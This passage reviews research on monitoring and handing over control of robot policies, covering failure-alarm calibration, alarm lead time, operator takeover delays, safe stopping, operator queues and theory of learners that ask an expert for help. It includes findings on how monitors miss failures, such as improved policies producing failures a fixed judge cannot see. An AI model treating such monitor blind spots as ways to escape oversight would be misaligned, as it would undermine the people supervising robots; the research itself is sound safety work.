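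The calibration data can also include changed scenes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) started from SAFE, a small network that reads a VLA's internal state and estimates the risk of failure. They ran the VLA again with distracting objects, clutter or reworded instructions, and added these trials to the data used to train the network and to set its moving threshold.

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with two VLAs in simulation and two on a real arm. One measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. SAFECAST averaged it over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. For the VLA π0 on the real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But more than half of those trials failed, so a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, a related model, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting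 failure.

Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. Adding cluttered trials to the calibration data helps with clutter, but it may do little for poor lighting if none of the calibration trials were poorly lit.

### Detection on real robots

VLA-FAIL combines two scores. One measures how far the VLA's last-layer features are from those in its training data. The other compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks and rises when the robot keeps changing its plan. The alarm sounds if either score reaches its threshold, whereas FIPER's standard rule requires both. Requiring only one catches more failures but weakens the guarantee, because if each threshold allows false alarms in 5% of successful trials, the two together may allow them in up to 10%.

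Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real manipulation tasks, including stacking, a long kitchen task and one that depended on the wording of the instruction. They used π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, with about 80 trials for each policy. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as the monitor catches more failures. It ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for X-VLA and from 0.63 to 0.96 for π0.5. The area also tends to be higher when a policy fails more often, so these results do not show that X-VLA is easier to monitor.

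The two scores worked best on different tasks. Changes of plan were a good signal when the robot made jerky movements, while the feature distance did better when the robot kept repeating a failed action. The feature distance also tended to give earlier warnings. Computing both added only 1–3 milliseconds to each decision.

VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither its features nor its plans look unusual. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL gives no formal safety guarantee and that safety around people cannot depend on it alone.

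### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm's lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure. The corridor robot is 1.2 m from the crate and needs 0.25 m to stop, so it must start braking within 0.95 seconds. An alarm after one second would come before the collision but too late to prevent it. The alarm must come even earlier to give the expert time to react.

To measure lead time, researchers need to know when each failure began. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected 500 simulated trials frame by frame for each of three VLAs. They marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. SAFE labels every step of a failed trial as a failure, even those where the robot is still working normally. FailureSpot's detector trains first on rough labels computed from signs in the robot's actions, such as freezing or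 inconsistent plans, and then on hand-marked labels for the few trials where it is least certain.

On tasks it had not trained on, FailureSpot separated failing steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.905 for π0, compared with 0.766 for the better version of SAFE. On OpenVLA, an open model that outputs one action at a time, FailureSpot's best result was 0.665, slightly below SAFE's 0.677. This may be partly because single actions do not overlap, so the detector has no successive plans to compare.

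FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average start of failure at the setting with the highest balanced accuracy. Some alarms may still have come late, because a very early alarm in one trial can offset a late one in another. Ma and colleagues found this setting by comparing 15 values of α on the evaluation trials, whereas a team has to choose α before deployment.

Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure's marked start. They averaged the share caught over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On a real robot, their detector, VLA-TuG, averaged 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones. Random alarms would average at most about 20%. The real-robot figures are noisy, but they suggest that timely warning on a new task is still difficult.

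### Why good ranking is not enough

Mahato and Ren (2026) show in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* how a score can rank moments well and still make a poor alarm. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, 20 times each, then repeated the trials with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

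Within the failed trials, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.972. A score based on how much OpenVLA's actions varied under small image changes reached 0.496, no better than chance. But when Mahato and Ren ran the classifier as an alarm on trials with unaltered images, it gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per trial. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed in 43 of those 100 trials, but an operator would still have to deal with several warnings in a typical trial.

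Much of the difference arises because few steps come just before a failure. Suppose a trial has 500 steps, of which the last 16 lead up to a failure. A monitor that flags 90% of those 16 and only 5% of the rest will raise about 14 correct warnings and 24 false ones. Most of its warnings will be wrong, even though it ranks the steps well.

Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in runs with unaltered images. A threshold based on the scores of individual steps allows many more alarms than one based on each trial's highest score, because a trial contains many steps. Using the highest scores would give fewer false alarms, but the monitor would probably miss more failures.

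Even the high AUROC may not carry over to new trials, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

### When a better policy fails in less visible ways

Teams usually keep improving a policy after they have built its monitor. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, studied how this affects a monitor that stays the same. In their simulation, a robot arm places a cube in a tray, and the monitor is a vision-language model that judges from one final image whether the arm succeeded. They improved the policy by repeatedly refitting it to attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes, without using the monitor's verdicts.

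The researchers focused on attempts that ended with the gripper still holding the cube above the tray floor.

| Average over 20 repetitions | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending with the cube still held above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted failures as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

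The tray's rim explains most of the change. The gap beneath the cube is obvious when the cube hangs above the rim, but the rim hides the gap from the camera when the cube hangs lower. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 low-hanging cubes and none of 160 high ones. Training removed most failures of both kinds, but the share of failures with the cube below the rim rose from 31% to 53%.

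The robot became safer to leave unattended because undetected failures fell by more than four fifths, but each remaining failure was more likely to go unnoticed. In the thousand-trial example, suppose training cuts the failures from 100 to 20 and the monitor's catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. Missed failures would drop from 30 to 12, but a team that still relied on the 70% figure would expect only 6.

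The study is limited because its controller was a script with a few adjustable numbers, and a neural network policy might behave differently. Refitting the script to all attempts, successful or not, had already raised the share of missed failures to 41%. The judge also assessed finished attempts and did not use a conformal threshold. Still, retraining changes a policy's successful trials as well as its failures, so a conformal threshold loses its guarantee until the team recalibrates it. Recalibration restores only the limit on false alarms, so the team also has to measure the catch rate again on the new policy's failures.

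### What calibration on failed trials would add

To limit missed failures, a team has to include failed trials in the calibration. Podolinsky and colleagues did this, using Learn-then-Test to search for a threshold that meets two targets with 90% confidence: alarms in at most a share α of successful trials, and timely alarms in at least a share β of failed ones.

For each candidate threshold, the method counted the successful trials with an alarm and the failed trials without a timely alarm. It accepted the candidate only if a threshold that missed either target would be very unlikely to produce counts that low. If no candidate passed, the method returned no threshold.

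The second target also gives a lower limit on how often an alarm is correct. If a share π of trials fail, that limit is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With π = 0.1, β = 0.7 and α = 0.05, the result is 0.61, as in the thousand-trial example. The 70% catch rate in that example was an estimate from tests, but here the calibration supports it with a stated confidence.

On familiar simulated tasks, both targets held in every run where the method accepted a threshold. The method found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the targets. This is useful to know before deployment because it means the evidence does not support the promised rates. On new tasks, among runs with an accepted threshold, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% and the target for timely alarms in 57–90%. The targets can therefore still be missed when conditions change, even if the calibration includes failures.

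The main difficulty is collecting the failures. Each simulated calibration set contained between 92 and 120 failed trials, and an AI model marked the start of each failure from video for about one cent per failed trial. Producing failures on real hardware is slower and can break things. On their real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful trials for each calibration, too few for the method to support both targets in most runs.

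Stricter targets require many more failed trials. Suppose a team has already fixed its threshold and wants 90% confidence that the monitor misses at most 30% of failures. With 100 failed trials, the monitor can miss at most 23. To show a miss rate of at most 1% with the same confidence, the team needs at least 230 failed trials, even if the monitor catches every one.

No team should cause 230 dangerous failures around people to calibrate an alarm. A team could stage the failures in simulation, or replace the crate in the corridor with a foam block, but the result would then apply only to failures that resemble the staged ones.

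## What the expert must be able to do after a handover

An early alarm prevents an accident only if the expert can act on it. A human expert has to notice the alarm, work out what is happening, take control, get the robot out of trouble and later give control back to the policy. Unless something else slows the robot, it keeps moving until the expert takes control.

Suppose the gate on the corridor robot sounds its alarm when the crate is 1.2 m ahead, and the operator needs 1.5 seconds to start braking. The robot moves at 1 m/s, so it hits the crate after 1.2 seconds, 0.3 seconds before the operator would start braking.

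For a robot moving at speed v, an operator with delay t and brakes that slow the robot at rate a, the distance needed is

vt + v²/(2a).

Here the robot travels 1.5 m during the operator's delay and 0.25 m while braking, for a total of 1.75 m, so better brakes would hardly help. The alarm would have to come at least 1.75 m from the crate, or the robot would have to drive no faster than about 0.71 m/s.

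### How long people take

Most measurements of this delay come from cars that drive themselves but can ask the person at the wheel to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which does not include putting a hand on the wheel.

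One analysis in their review covers 520 takeover cases. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Another analysis covers 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, and the means by manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The 1.5 seconds assumed for the corridor is therefore plausible, but many people would take longer.

Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the average, because a few people take much longer than the rest. If nine of ten operators respond in 2 seconds and the tenth needs 9, the mean is 2.7 seconds, but a system that allows 3 seconds will always fail the tenth operator. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a small driving study of sounds and smells as warnings, shows the same pattern. The nine drivers who received only a sound took 3.78 seconds on average, but their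 median was 2.76 seconds.

Demanding side tasks before a handover also tend to lengthen the driver's takeover time. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched modes sooner, but their awareness added little to predictions of when they would deliberately take control.

Some cars give drivers far less time than they need to take over. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms and ignore them.

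A remote operator has more to do than a driver who is already in the car. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who confirms the notification, connects to the vehicle, assesses the scene, and then takes over only if the vehicle has reached a safe state.

### Supervisors who intervene late

People can also take over late when they are watching the robot without an alarm. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervised simulated cars and took over when the policy made mistakes. Some did not react in time. Others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took control too late to prevent a crash.

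Late interventions also provide worse training data. If the supervisor takes over just before the car hits a tree, the policy learns how to swerve away from trees, but not how to avoid drifting off the road. Zhu and colleagues measured this on a simulated humanoid, with a trained controller as the expert. They gave HG-DAgger equal amounts of expert data with different delays. The resulting policies earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

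Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention, asks the supervisor to grade each intervention from 1 to 4. A grade of 1 means that the car had made only a minor mistake, and 4 means that it had already crashed or that the supervisor could no longer save it. The method treats this grade as the amount of accumulated error, α, that the supervisor tolerated before acting. If stretch i of driving triggered an intervention at tolerance αᵢ, stretch j triggered none at tolerance αⱼ, and αᵢ is at least as large as αⱼ, then

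cost(i) > αᵢ ≥ αⱼ ≥ cost(j).

The algorithm learns a cost function from many such comparisons. It then trains the policy to copy the expert and to keep this cost low, including in states where the expert never acted.

| Simulated road | Runs ending in a crash or a serious lane violation, HG-DAgger | The same, Learning from Delayed Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
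| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

The improvement on the highway is large, but about a third of the runs there still ended badly. The grades also have to be fairly accurate. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' own grades with the tolerance they had asked the supervisors to aim for, the share of highway runs that ended badly rose to 58%.

### Braking before asking for help

As soon as the alarm sounds, the corridor robot can brake, or at least slow down, while it waits for the operator.

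| Response to an alarm 1.2 m from the crate | Outcome if the operator starts braking after 1.5 s |
|---|---|
| Ask for help and keep driving at 1 m/s | Hits the crate at full speed |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s and ask for help | Stops about 0.33 m before the crate |
| Stop and ask for help | Stops 0.95 m before the crate |

If the robot stops before the handover, an operator who takes a minute to respond delays the delivery but does not cause a collision. The operator's job is then to get the robot moving again. Safety depends on the automatic fallback rather than on the operator's speed, and engineers can sometimes prove the fallback safe if they know the robot's dynamics.

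However, stopping is not safe for every robot. A robot that balances on two legs or two wheels stays upright only by constantly correcting its position. A rough model is a weight on top of a one-metre pole that pivots freely at the ground. If the pole leans by 1° when the corrections stop, it will lean by more than 50° after 1.5 seconds. Such a robot has to keep balancing, or lower itself in a controlled way, until help arrives.

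Stopping a robot arm that is carrying a load raises a similar problem. If stopping cuts power to the motors, the gripper may drop the load. If the arm instead holds its position, the load stays up, but a pan held over a flame keeps heating.

### Teaching a policy to hold still

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a VLA begin a simulated task, then gave control to a copy of the model retrained not to do that task. Some retrained copies never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over midway. Others left a bottle-placing task unfinished but dropped the bottle.

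Their method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), teaches the model what to do instead of a prohibited task. It takes demonstrations of that task and keeps the images and the instruction, but replaces the recorded actions with ones that keep the arm still and repeat the gripper command from that moment in the demonstration. A robot that is holding something therefore keeps holding it. Training gives equal weight to these examples and to ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks. Without the ordinary demonstrations, the model lost every permitted skill the researchers tested.

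On three sets of simulated tasks, the original model completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of runs after a takeover, compared with 1.3% for SAFI. The researchers recorded no drops or falls with SAFI, compared with 12.1% of runs for the original model. On the two sets where they tracked the held object, it ended up an average of 3.1 cm from its position at the takeover.

Liu and colleagues observed no drops, but they included only tasks in which a simple scripted hold had already proved safe. Their results therefore show that a VLA can learn to hold still, but not that holding still is the right response in general. They acknowledge that an unstable object, or contact already under way, may require controlled motion such as putting the object down. A gate with a reliable alarm could also send the scripted hold directly, without any retraining.

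### Taking control of a robot hand

A handover can cause an accident even if the expert reacts quickly. Operators often control a robot hand remotely by wearing a glove, and the robot copies the pose of their fingers. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, switching control directly to the operator commands the robot to open its hand. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this sudden change a gesture jump.

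Their solution copies the operator's movements instead of the operator's pose. Let v(t) be the vector from the wrist to a fingertip at time t, and t₀ the moment of takeover. The controller looks for robot finger positions that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) = v_human(t) − v_human(t₀),

after scaling the human hand to the size of the robot's. If the operator's fingers do not move, the robot's fingers do not move either, and the grip holds. Further terms in the calculation keep the fingers from colliding and help them pinch small objects.

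Li and colleagues tested the method on a real two-armed robot, with 30 takeovers for each task and method. Direct switching often made the robot drop its tool or release the drill's trigger. With the new method, the grip stayed stable in nearly every takeover. On a task with a bread clip, the average jump in the hand's joint commands fell by 99.8%.

Once in control, operators had to repeat a grasp only once in ten trials of picking up small parts, compared with eight times under ordinary remote control. But they managed to press the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten under ordinary control, because the robot's fingers no longer matched their own exactly.

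Another approach is to pause the robot during the transfer. *ROVE* (2026) studies a humanoid robot from XPENG Robotics. The policy stops sending commands while the operator, who sees through a headset, moves into roughly the robot's pose. This suits tasks such as wiping a whiteboard, where nothing goes wrong during a pause. Even so, skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back at first. A policy trained with HG-DAgger on all the operators' actions often hesitated too, and it did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations.

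### When the recovery fails

DAgger's guarantee is useful only if the expert can recover from a mistake, and recent results with AI supervisors suggest that recovery is often the hardest part.

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboHarness-Zero, in which a vision-language model supervises a VLA in simulated kitchens. By default, the supervisor checks the robot's progress after every eight seconds of motion. If the robot has stalled or is going for the wrong object, the supervisor first rewords the instruction. After two confirmed physical failures at the same step, such as missed grasps, it may take over for a limited time by writing code that moves the arm. It then returns control to the VLA.

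With GPT-6 Astra as supervisor, the success rate over 200 scenes rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. But Shen and colleagues also examined 80 runs supervised by another model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In those runs, only 11 of 35 failed attempts at a skill recovered after the supervisor intervened. Another 22 remained unfinished, and the outcome of two was unclear. The supervisor took over the arm in 25 of the 35 cases, and nine of those recovered.

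Astra did better. The robot later completed the affected step in 20 of the 35 cases where Astra first intervened directly after an error. Several of the remaining problems arose after the takeover had begun. Safety rules blocked six retries or handovers, and in five cases the VLA could not find or choose the right object after regaining control. In three scenes that the VLA had solved without supervision, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second try.

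An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Let b be the policy's success rate alone, r the share of those successes that survive supervision, and s the share of failures that the supervisor rescues. Supervision raises the success rate only if

(1 − b)s > b(1 − r).

Astra's rescue rate s was 43.5%. If a policy already succeeds 95% of the time, a supervisor with that rescue rate has to preserve about 98% of the successes to avoid lowering the overall success rate. Astra preserved 90.4%, although some of the losses may have been chance, since the same 11 scenes also failed in a comparison run without a supervisor.

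Speed is another obstacle. Waiting for the supervising model's answers took up 87% of the running time. This did not count against the robot in simulation, where the time limit was a number of control steps, but conditions in a real kitchen would keep changing while the robot waited.

### Giving control back

A robot may repeat its mistake if it returns to its policy too early, but returning too late wastes the operator's time. In Moletta, Welle and colleagues' *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), the operator decides when the policy resumes, holding down a trigger to take control and releasing it to give control back.

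*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates both decisions. The system stores the camera images and actions from the policy's training data. During a task, it looks for stored images that resemble the current view, then checks whether the policy's proposed actions resemble the actions recorded with those images. A proposal passes only if both the view and the actions are similar enough. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions in the background, and the system tests those too.

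Switching to the expert and switching back to the policy have separate thresholds, both set from six successful demonstrations that the policy has not trained on. To keep control, the policy's scores must be no worse than the worst 5% from those demonstrations. The standard for regaining control is stricter, as in ThriftyDAgger, and requires scores better than the worst 30%. Each switch also requires two consecutive results that agree.

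Tang and Zhi tested these decisions on a real robot that had to open a box. They moved the box by 5 cm in ten trials and did not move it in ten others. Recall is the share of necessary switches that the system made, and precision is the share of its switches that were correct.

| System | Recall, to operator | Precision, to operator | Recall, back to policy | Precision, back to policy | Undisturbed trials with a needless switch |
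|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | None made | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, slower return setting | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 90% |

LazyDAgger never gave control back to the policy because it relies on disagreement between the policy and the operator, which stayed high during the recovery. RND-DAgger uses the same novelty threshold for switching in both directions, and it often switched back to the operator right after returning control to the policy.

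AutoIntervene's perfect scores come from one task and one kind of disturbance. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a true miss rate of about 26%. A switch to the operator also counted as a success up to three seconds after the failed grasp. That is early enough to collect a correction for training, but the corridor robot would have hit the crate long before then.

Over seven tasks and two rounds of retraining, operators spent an average of 123 seconds per task in control with automatic switching, compared with 180 seconds when they chose when to switch. The retrained policies succeeded in 80% of trials with automatic switching and 69% with manual switching.

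### One operator and many robots

An operator helping one robot cannot respond to another. Suppose that, on average, each robot asks for help once an hour and each request takes the operator one minute. If requests arrive independently and their lengths are exponentially distributed, as in the standard queueing model, the waiting time grows with the number of robots as follows.

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator starts |
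|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 11 minutes |

Even with 20 robots, the average wait is much longer than the reaction times measured in cars. A robot that shares its operator with others must therefore be able to wait safely. False alarms lengthen the queue. An operator who stays in control for longer can be interrupted less often. In simulated tests of *AURA* (2026), a system for remotely supervised city navigation, longer takeovers led to fewer separate ones because some later problems arose while the person was still in control.

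The table assumes that requests are independent, but robots in the same place often run into trouble for the same reason. If all 20 robots ask for help at once and each request takes one minute, the last one waits 19 minutes.

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where the company Waymo runs robotaxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

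The cars had stopped before asking for help, as the corridor robot should, but a car stopped in traffic can be dangerous. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or during a fire. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, so the same event can make many robots ask for help and cut them off from the people who would provide it.

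Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants advise the cars and do not drive them (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), which is partly why this ratio is possible. Robots that need someone to take over within seconds would require far more assistants per robot. An investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that remote assistance practices vary widely between companies, which disclose little about them.

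After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. Adding operators would also shorten the queue, but it may not be enough if the robots obstruct each other. Stanford CIS, an internet law and policy centre, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An operator may then have to free the blocking vehicle first, even if the blocked vehicle's request came earlier.

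## What has been proved about learners that ask an expert for help

The gates described so far have been tested in experiments, and some have a statistical limit on false alarms, but none has a proof that asking for help keeps accidents rare. Theorists have proved such results for idealised learners, which, unlike most deployed robots, keep learning from the expert's answers for as long as they run.

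### An imitator that underestimates every action

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator in a world that never resets after a mistake. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the expert, with prior weights that sum to 1. Each candidate gives a probability for every action in every situation. Whenever the expert acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the candidates that gave the action a higher probability.

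At each step, the imitator ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller value keeps more candidates. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives it, and takes the action with that probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the expert for help.

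Suppose the corridor robot has kept two candidates. One predicts that the expert would continue with probability 0.9 and brake with probability 0.1, while the other predicts 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest values are 0.3 for continuing and 0.1 for braking. These sum to 0.4, so the robot asks with the remaining probability of 0.6. If the two predictions were identical, it would never ask.

Cohen and colleagues prove that requests become rare. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over an endless run is at most

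S = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the candidate that matches the expert. That candidate stays on the kept list throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, events that are extremely unlikely under the expert stay unlikely under the imitator.

This is because the lowest probability on the list cannot exceed the true one, so the imitator never picks an action on its own more often than the expert would. Including the times when it asks, each action is at most 1 + θₜ times as likely as under the expert. The product of these factors over all steps limits how much more likely any sequence of events can become, so an event that the expert would never cause still has a probability of zero.

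The bound is extremely weak for events that are merely rare. In a toy test, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It had 531,441 candidates, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the expert about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of recommendations, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound is then uninformative about an event unless its probability under the expert has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point, so the theorem cannot explain why the algorithm worked so well in this test.

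The theorem also requires the list to contain an exact model of the expert, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. The designer has to set α well below that model's prior weight without knowing which model it is. The set of actions must be finite too. Rounding the commands for seven joints to ten levels each would make it finite but give ten million actions, and S grows in proportion to the number of actions.

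Later work applies the same caution to systems that maximise a reward. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to any action that a faintly plausible candidate might take, and an optimiser restrained by it can exploit this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes restraining the optimiser with the cautious imitator instead, on the principle "Don't do anything I might never do".

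In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by giving it a prior that allows for a reward of −L, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees a risk of −L mainly in new situations, and it hands control to an expert whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. When acting on its own, the agent never causes an event before an expert has caused it, provided that L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. The agent is not computable, and it also avoids new things that would have been beneficial.

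### Why asking rarely can be fatal

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks the expert for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe, defined as an irreparable error. The product of these probabilities over all rounds is the chance of survival. The learner's regret is the expert's chance of survival minus its own when both face the same situations. The paper does not assume a list of candidates with prior weights.

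The first result is that regret can approach 1 if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When regret is close to 1, the expert would certainly survive but the learner almost certainly does not.

The proof places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Risk changes gradually along the line, which makes a wrong action in a narrow section nearly harmless. With 10,000 sections, for example, a wrong action might have at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe.

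If the learner faces a million rounds and asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will guess wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of surviving all of those rounds is about one in 77,000. A learner that asked more often could cover these sections, but the proof would then use more sections, each narrower.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

The learner can do much better if the expert's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough, provided the situations do not concentrate too heavily on a few points. For two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of choices. The coin tosses in the negative result allow any combination, so the VC dimension there is infinite.

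The other assumption is local generalisation, which means that the expert's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Write m(x) for the expert's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe there. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple form of the resulting rule. A weighted vote among candidate policies proposes an action. The learner then searches its memory of states where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, considering only those where the expert took the proposed action. If the nearest of these is more than ε from the current state, the learner asks the expert and adds the answer to its memory. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. Occasionally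 it also asks at random, to update the votes. For example, if the corridor robot proposes to continue, it ignores remembered states in which the expert braked, however similar they look to the current one.

The voting limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one to Lε. The designer chooses a smaller ε for longer runs, so the total harm shrinks towards zero even though the number of mistakes grows. The robot asks for help less often over time because the remembered answers cover more of the region it visits.

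The 2024 result covered only survival, with the expert judged in whatever situations the learner had reached. The 2025 extension starts the expert and the learner from the same state, runs them separately and compares their total rewards, so a robot that has driven into a ditch is compared with an expert who is still on the road. Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most T + 1 times the bound on total harm. Each mistake slightly changes which states are likely to follow. These changes add up to no more than the total harm, and can reduce the reward at each of the T steps by at most that amount. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the total harm does so over longer runs.

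The guarantee weakens quickly as n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, increases. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the share of steps on which the learner asks for help falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| Dimensions of the state | Request rate after a million steps, relative to the start | Steps until the rate falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |
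| 100 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

At ten decisions per second, 10²² steps would take about 30 trillion years. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that initial data could greatly reduce the number of requests. An imitation policy's demonstrations provide such data, although they cover few of the states near danger.

A learner with no expert to ask may still have the option of doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proves that a learner with this option can avoid irreparable errors and still learn to do well, as long as not every input is far from what it knows. The result applies to a wheeled robot that can stop safely, but not to one that has to keep its balance. The guarantee again weakens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

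### EGPO's bound on risk

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, bound the risk of a gate that checks how likely the expert would be to take each action the learner proposes. Their method, EGPO, trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning while an expert can take over. The expert is itself a trained policy, and the gate has access to its probability density E(a | s) for action a in state s. The gate allows the learner's action if this density is at least η, and otherwise the expert acts.

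The theorem assumes that in every state the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε. The bound, as derived in the appendix, is

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)].

V is the expected number of unsafe steps under the expert's supervision, where an unsafe step k steps ahead counts as γᵏ. K is the largest number of actions that the gate accepts in any state.

The 1 in the brackets accounts for the expert's own risk of ε per step. The term 1/η covers accepted actions that are immediately unsafe. Because the expert gives every accepted action a density of at least η, the unsafe ones can occupy at most ε/η of the action space. The last term covers actions that lead to a different state, from which the expert's future risk is at most ε/(1 − γ).

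With γ = 0.99, the value Peng and colleagues used, and ε = 0.001, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the expert alone would have a V of at most 0.1. The brackets come to 120, so the bound is 12. Even a car that was unsafe at every step would only have a V of 100. To bring the bound down to 0.01, the expert's chance of erring at each step would have to be below about 1 in 1.2 million in every state. The expert in the paper's driving experiment averaged 1.26 collisions per episode of at most 1,500 steps, so its ε was at least 0.0008.

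Discounting also gives late accidents little weight. With γ at 0.99, an unsafe step after 300 steps counts as only 0.05, so V can be low even when a crash near the end of a long drive is likely.

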